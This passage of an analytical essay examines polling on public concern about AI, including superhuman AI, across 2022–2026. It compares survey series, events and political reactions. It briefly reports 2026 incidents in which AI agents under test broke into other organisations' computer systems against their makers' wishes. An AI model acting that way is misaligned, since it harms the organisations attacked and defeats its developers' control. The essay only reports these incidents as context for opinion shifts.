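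That is a good reply to anyone who says that all the warnings are advertising, but it doesn't show that the executives are sincere. A chief executive could exaggerate for money even if Hinton was sincere. Advertising might explain some of the talk since 2022, but it doesn't explain where the idea came from. Good and Bostrom described superhuman machines when nobody had one to sell, and Legg says he made his forecast more than two decades ago, as a software engineer, years before he had a company.

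Using money to explain both the silence about superhuman AI and the talk about it can fit any outcome, unless the explanation specifies who gains from each and when. In one version that does, a researcher who raised AGI while it was a disreputable subject risked their standing and gained nothing. Once investors wanted AGI, a company could profit by promising it, and profit further by persuading politicians that it needed few rules. If this version is right, such a company would talk a lot about superhuman abilities and much less about superhuman dangers, except perhaps when a warning helped it look responsible.

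Legg doesn't quite fit this pattern, because he discussed the dangers with job applicants even though that can only have made recruiting harder. But he thinks there is a 70% chance that by 2028 researchers will have worked out how to make such systems behave as intended, and he argues that pessimists have failed to update their views in light of progress. A critic could say that his optimism suits his employer, and he could answer that the pessimists also have reputations to protect, but neither point helps establish whether 70% is too high.

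## What changed attention: comparisons before and after events

Bengio explained his change of mind from memory. Pollsters who ask the same question before and after an event don't rely on memory, and they avoid much of the trouble with wording. If a question makes people sound 10 points more worried than they are, it does so both times, and the 10 points cancel when we subtract one result from the other. So a badly worded question can still measure change well, as long as the wording stays the same.

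Our World in Data points out that long, comparable survey series on AI are rare because most surveys cover a single point in time. The series that exist mostly concern AI in general, jobs or daily life, so they are better evidence of when people turned against AI than of what people think about superhuman AI.

Picking famous events also creates a selection effect, because we remember the events that attention followed. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the *New York Times*'s coverage of AI began to rise steeply only twelve years later.

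### A book and an open letter, 2014–15

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In January 2015 many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) describes the reaction to the book, including Musk's gift of $10 million for safety research, $1.5 million of which went to a centre led by Bostrom. Bostrom said his ideas had gained ground at large technology companies. Other writers published articles arguing that Musk and Gates were wrong, often by pointing to the limits of AI at the time. Brundage thought these articles missed the point, because keeping superintelligent systems safe was hard enough to justify research even if they were decades away.

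A few rich and well-placed people had engaged. It is unknown whether the public had, because pollsters rarely asked about superhuman AI at the time. The best long-term data are Fast and Horvitz's counts of newspaper articles about AI, which began rising steeply about five years before the book appeared. The book may still have changed what the articles were about, since Fast and Horvitz also found that worries about losing control of AI had grown in the last years of their data.

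Bengio's case lets us separate the effect of warnings from the effect of working AI systems, at least for one person, because he encountered them at different times. Brundage quotes him arguing in 2015 that AI might hit a "wall" of growing complexity, which might also limit human intelligence. Neither the debate over Bostrom's book nor Russell's 2019 book alarmed him, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did within months.

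### ChatGPT and the extinction statement, 2022–23

Six months after ChatGPT's release, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction that ControlAI later showed to British lawmakers.

News coverage jumped as soon as ChatGPT came out, and public concern rose within months. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said so was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. By August 2023 it was 52%.

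It was still 52% in June 2026, according to Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Only 9% were then more excited than concerned. Roser compares this ratio of more than five to one with about two to one in 2021, which makes it look as though opinion soured steadily over five years. In fact nearly all the rise in concern happened in about eight months. (Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, as Roser notes, so comparisons with that year are a little less exact.)

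Those eight months included ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4 and the extinction statement. Another repeated question helps to separate the statement's effect from that of the other events. YouGov asked US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an online discussion, reports that 46% were concerned in spring 2023, before the statement. That November, YouGov (2023) put the question to 1,989 adults, and about 43% chose one of the two most worried answers. One participant in the discussion thought the wording biased the results, but the same wording would have had much the same bias in both polls.

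So there is no sign that the statement made more people fear extinction, although it might have caused a brief rise that faded before November. Workers' fears for their own jobs didn't grow in the next two years either. In both July 2023 and 2025, YouGov found that 35% of American workers worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023 suggest that the new systems led AI researchers to expect machines able to outperform people at every task sooner, but not to consider such machines more dangerous.

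### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In September, the Anthropic researcher resigned and the executives called for slower development.

The best series for judging the effect began well before that. Quinnipiac University asked US adults in April 2025 whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 44% said more harm. In March 2026, 55% did. By late September, after the incidents and the warnings, the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac University described as little changed. The margin of error for the change from March to September is

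$$\sqrt{3.3^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.8 \text{ points},$$

so there could have been a real rise of up to about three points, but not a large one.

Reuters/Ipsos polls covered a shorter period, in which the share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If both samples had about 1,280 people, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The August poll also came after the July incidents, so the comparison can only show the effect of the warnings. In September, 69% said they had followed the calls for a slowdown, so the small change can't be because nobody heard them.

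The earlier 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's series is harder to attribute because no single event explains it. The share who expected more good than harm fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the rise may have come from people making up their minds. Over the same eleven months, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Among people with jobs, the share concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. But people were no more likely to say that AI already affected their daily lives, so they seem to have been reacting to what they expected AI to do.

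Much in the news could have shaped those expectations. The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* mentions four technology companies' plans to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, local fights over data centres, military uses of AI, and a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "unusually painful" disruption to jobs.

Other poll series also show that worry about jobs grew before the summer. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025, with a rise of 13 points among adults under 30. Pew's figures for a similar question were 64% in 2024 and 71% in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Since 2020, Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's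 "tremendous potential" and one about its "significant risks", such as job loss and misuse of data. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49% by 2026.

| Series | What people said | Earlier readings | 2026, before September | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023) | 52% (June) | |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) | 53% |
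| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | | 36% (August) | 39% |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (May) | |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (spring 2023), 43% (November 2023) | | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast two months before the incidents. In May, 71% of respondents in an Economist/YouGov poll said so, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, 64% said the same in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so they don't show that the share fell.

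The main evidence on the other side comes from YouGov. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* describes a rise in concern in the United States, based on a poll taken in the third week of September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a rise in Britain. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44% (last row of the table).

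Both pollsters could be right, because they asked about different things. Someone can decide in September that AI might kill everybody and still expect it to do more good than harm in her daily life. Fear of extinction may have risen that month, mostly on the left, without much effect on Quinnipiac's figure. But YouGov's comparison starts in 2023, so liberals could have changed their minds at any time in those three years.

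On this evidence, general concern about AI changed little in 2026. People had mostly formed that concern by the end of 2023, and it hardened over the following two years. The summer and autumn of 2026 mainly added news coverage and political action.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Three things could have moved people in each episode: what AI could visibly do, incidents in which it did harm, and warnings from people who build it. Suppose that each adds to concern separately, so that the change in concern is

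$$\Delta S = a\,\Delta C + b\,\Delta I + c\,\Delta W,$$

where $C$ is visible capability, $I$ is incidents and $W$ is warnings. If all three go up by one unit in the same month and concern rises by 12 points, all we learn is that $a + b + c = 12$. Capability could account for all of it, or none.

To separate the causes better, we need times when one changed and the others didn't. The extinction statement came close, since it was a warning issued a few months after the big jump in capability, and it had no visible effect on YouGov's figure. The incidents and warnings of 2026 were about two months apart, but they were not independent. The September warnings were partly about rogue agents, so the incidents gave people a reason to believe them. The incidents also displayed capability, because an agent has to be good at breaking into computers before it can do so against its makers' wishes.

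The equation may also be wrong. A warning that machines will become dangerous probably has little effect on someone who has only seen machines that perform poorly. If warnings work only once people have seen capable machines, the effect can't be divided into a percentage due to the warnings and a percentage due to the machines.

Comparing groups can help identify causes when comparing dates can't. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same product releases, incidents and warnings, yet between 2023 and 2026 YouGov's measure rose 19 points among liberals and fell 1 point among conservatives. A cause that affected everyone equally can't explain that 20-point difference. Party loyalty is an obvious candidate, especially after President Trump sided with the AI industry. But liberals may also have reacted more strongly to the same news, and some people probably changed how they describe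 their politics.

### How the explanations fare

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, though few people can have changed their views of long-run economic growth or the soul in that time. So a short historical perspective and resistance to mechanistic views of the mind can't have been firm barriers to concern, at least for those who changed their minds. Either one might still have determined how striking a demonstration people needed. People who judge by their own lifetimes had never encountered a machine that could hold a conversation, so one could surprise them even if they knew no history.

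Pew's figures fit poorly with the explanation that unfamiliarity with AI kept people calm. If it had, concern should have grown gradually as people got to know AI, but it jumped and then stayed at about half while use spread. Quinnipiac's figures fit better. The share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, and Quinnipiac's measure of harm rose too. However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of adults who never used AI increased from 16% in February and March 2026 to 21% in June and July. Use is also a poor measure of familiarity, because using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works.

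The weak-evidence explanation, which predicts that opinion will follow technical results, fits researchers better than the public. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed forecast earlier dates after ChatGPT and still earlier ones by December 2024, when they also thought a disaster more likely than before. The public reacted to one result in 2023, but its level of concern, as measured by Pew, hardly changed over the next three years even though AI systems improved enormously.

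People who were only waiting for others to speak should have reacted when respected scientists spoke out in May 2023 and again in September 2026. The repeated measures show no reaction from the public as a whole either time. Waiting for others may better explain how politicians behaved, since the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed paid close attention to who had signed the 2023 statement.

More pressing worries best explain why voters have been slow to engage with superhuman AI. The concern that grew in 2025 and early 2026 was about jobs, schools and daily life, and when people did act, they often opposed a building near their homes.

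### What politicians did

In September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Trump rejected it, saying America should lead the AI race, according to The Blaze. He argued that a slowdown would give China an advantage. He also dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and called the technology leaders' agreement to police themselves a "constitution", according to The Pulse of NH. In October White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said he was determined both to keep America ahead in superintelligence and to protect American consumers (iDNES.cz, *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, in Czech).

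Trump's reasoning about AI was more popular than his handling of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a mid-September poll in which most Americans thought the country needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely. But in the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Self-policing also depends on people the public doesn't trust. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and that 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

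Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration's policy, particularly its support for data centres, which became an issue in close races in Ohio and Michigan. About half of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed new data centres. Kyle Kondik, an election analyst at the University of Virginia, told the *Washington Post* that the White House was not noticing the public's mood.

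In November, voters approved most of the local measures to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some were outright bans while others only required approval for new sites or changed zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes broad limits on data centres, but the caution is reasonable. Sanders treated the results as a reason for a national ban.

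In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre about possible reasons for their opposition, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll listed no other reasons, so we don't know how many were also worried about dangerous AI.

Political interest in the subject was already growing before the incidents. ControlAI's support among British lawmakers, for example, had grown several-fold by then. The events of 2026 probably sped up an existing trend, at least in Britain.

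In June 2026, a month before the incidents, pollsters working with The Argument discussed what might make voters give AI a higher priority. One of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, feared it would take "a crisis". Jain compared AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. The incidents of July 2026 had no such effect, and the economy was still voters' main concern in November. One difference is that the abortion decision quickly changed what many women could do in their own states, whereas few voters had any dealings with the organisations the agents attacked.

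### Whether 2026 was a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 claim that no event before superhuman AI arrives would make it respectable to be alarmed now looks wrong. By September 2026, a senator had proposed banning superintelligence and the heads of leading AI companies had publicly asked for a slower pace. An ordinary person who said she was frightened could have pointed to many prominent people who were also alarmed.

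Yudkowsky also expected that people wouldn't act together without an alarm, and this prediction has held up better. After the September warnings, the president said there was no danger, the senator wanted a ban, and the companies promised to monitor each other. Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no alarm needs a threshold set in advance, such as a binding law that slows development. Without one, a defender could cite these divided responses as proof that the warnings were not an alarm, and no event would ever count against the claim.

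The flat polls are weaker evidence against an alarm than they seem, because an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense makes worry public and need not increase it. If everyone in a room is already privately worried, an alarm could send them all to the door without making anyone more worried. Quinnipiac's steady 53% and the sudden public argument among executives and politicians are reasonably consistent with this explanation. To test it, pollsters would have had to ask people before and after September how many of their fellow citizens they thought were worried, but the polls here record only people's own views.

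Several of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 declined to work on AI safety because they first wanted to see an example of the danger in a current system. The incidents of July 2026 were arguably such an example. Interviewing the same researchers again could test Yudkowsky's prediction that people who ask for a sign will explain it away when it comes.
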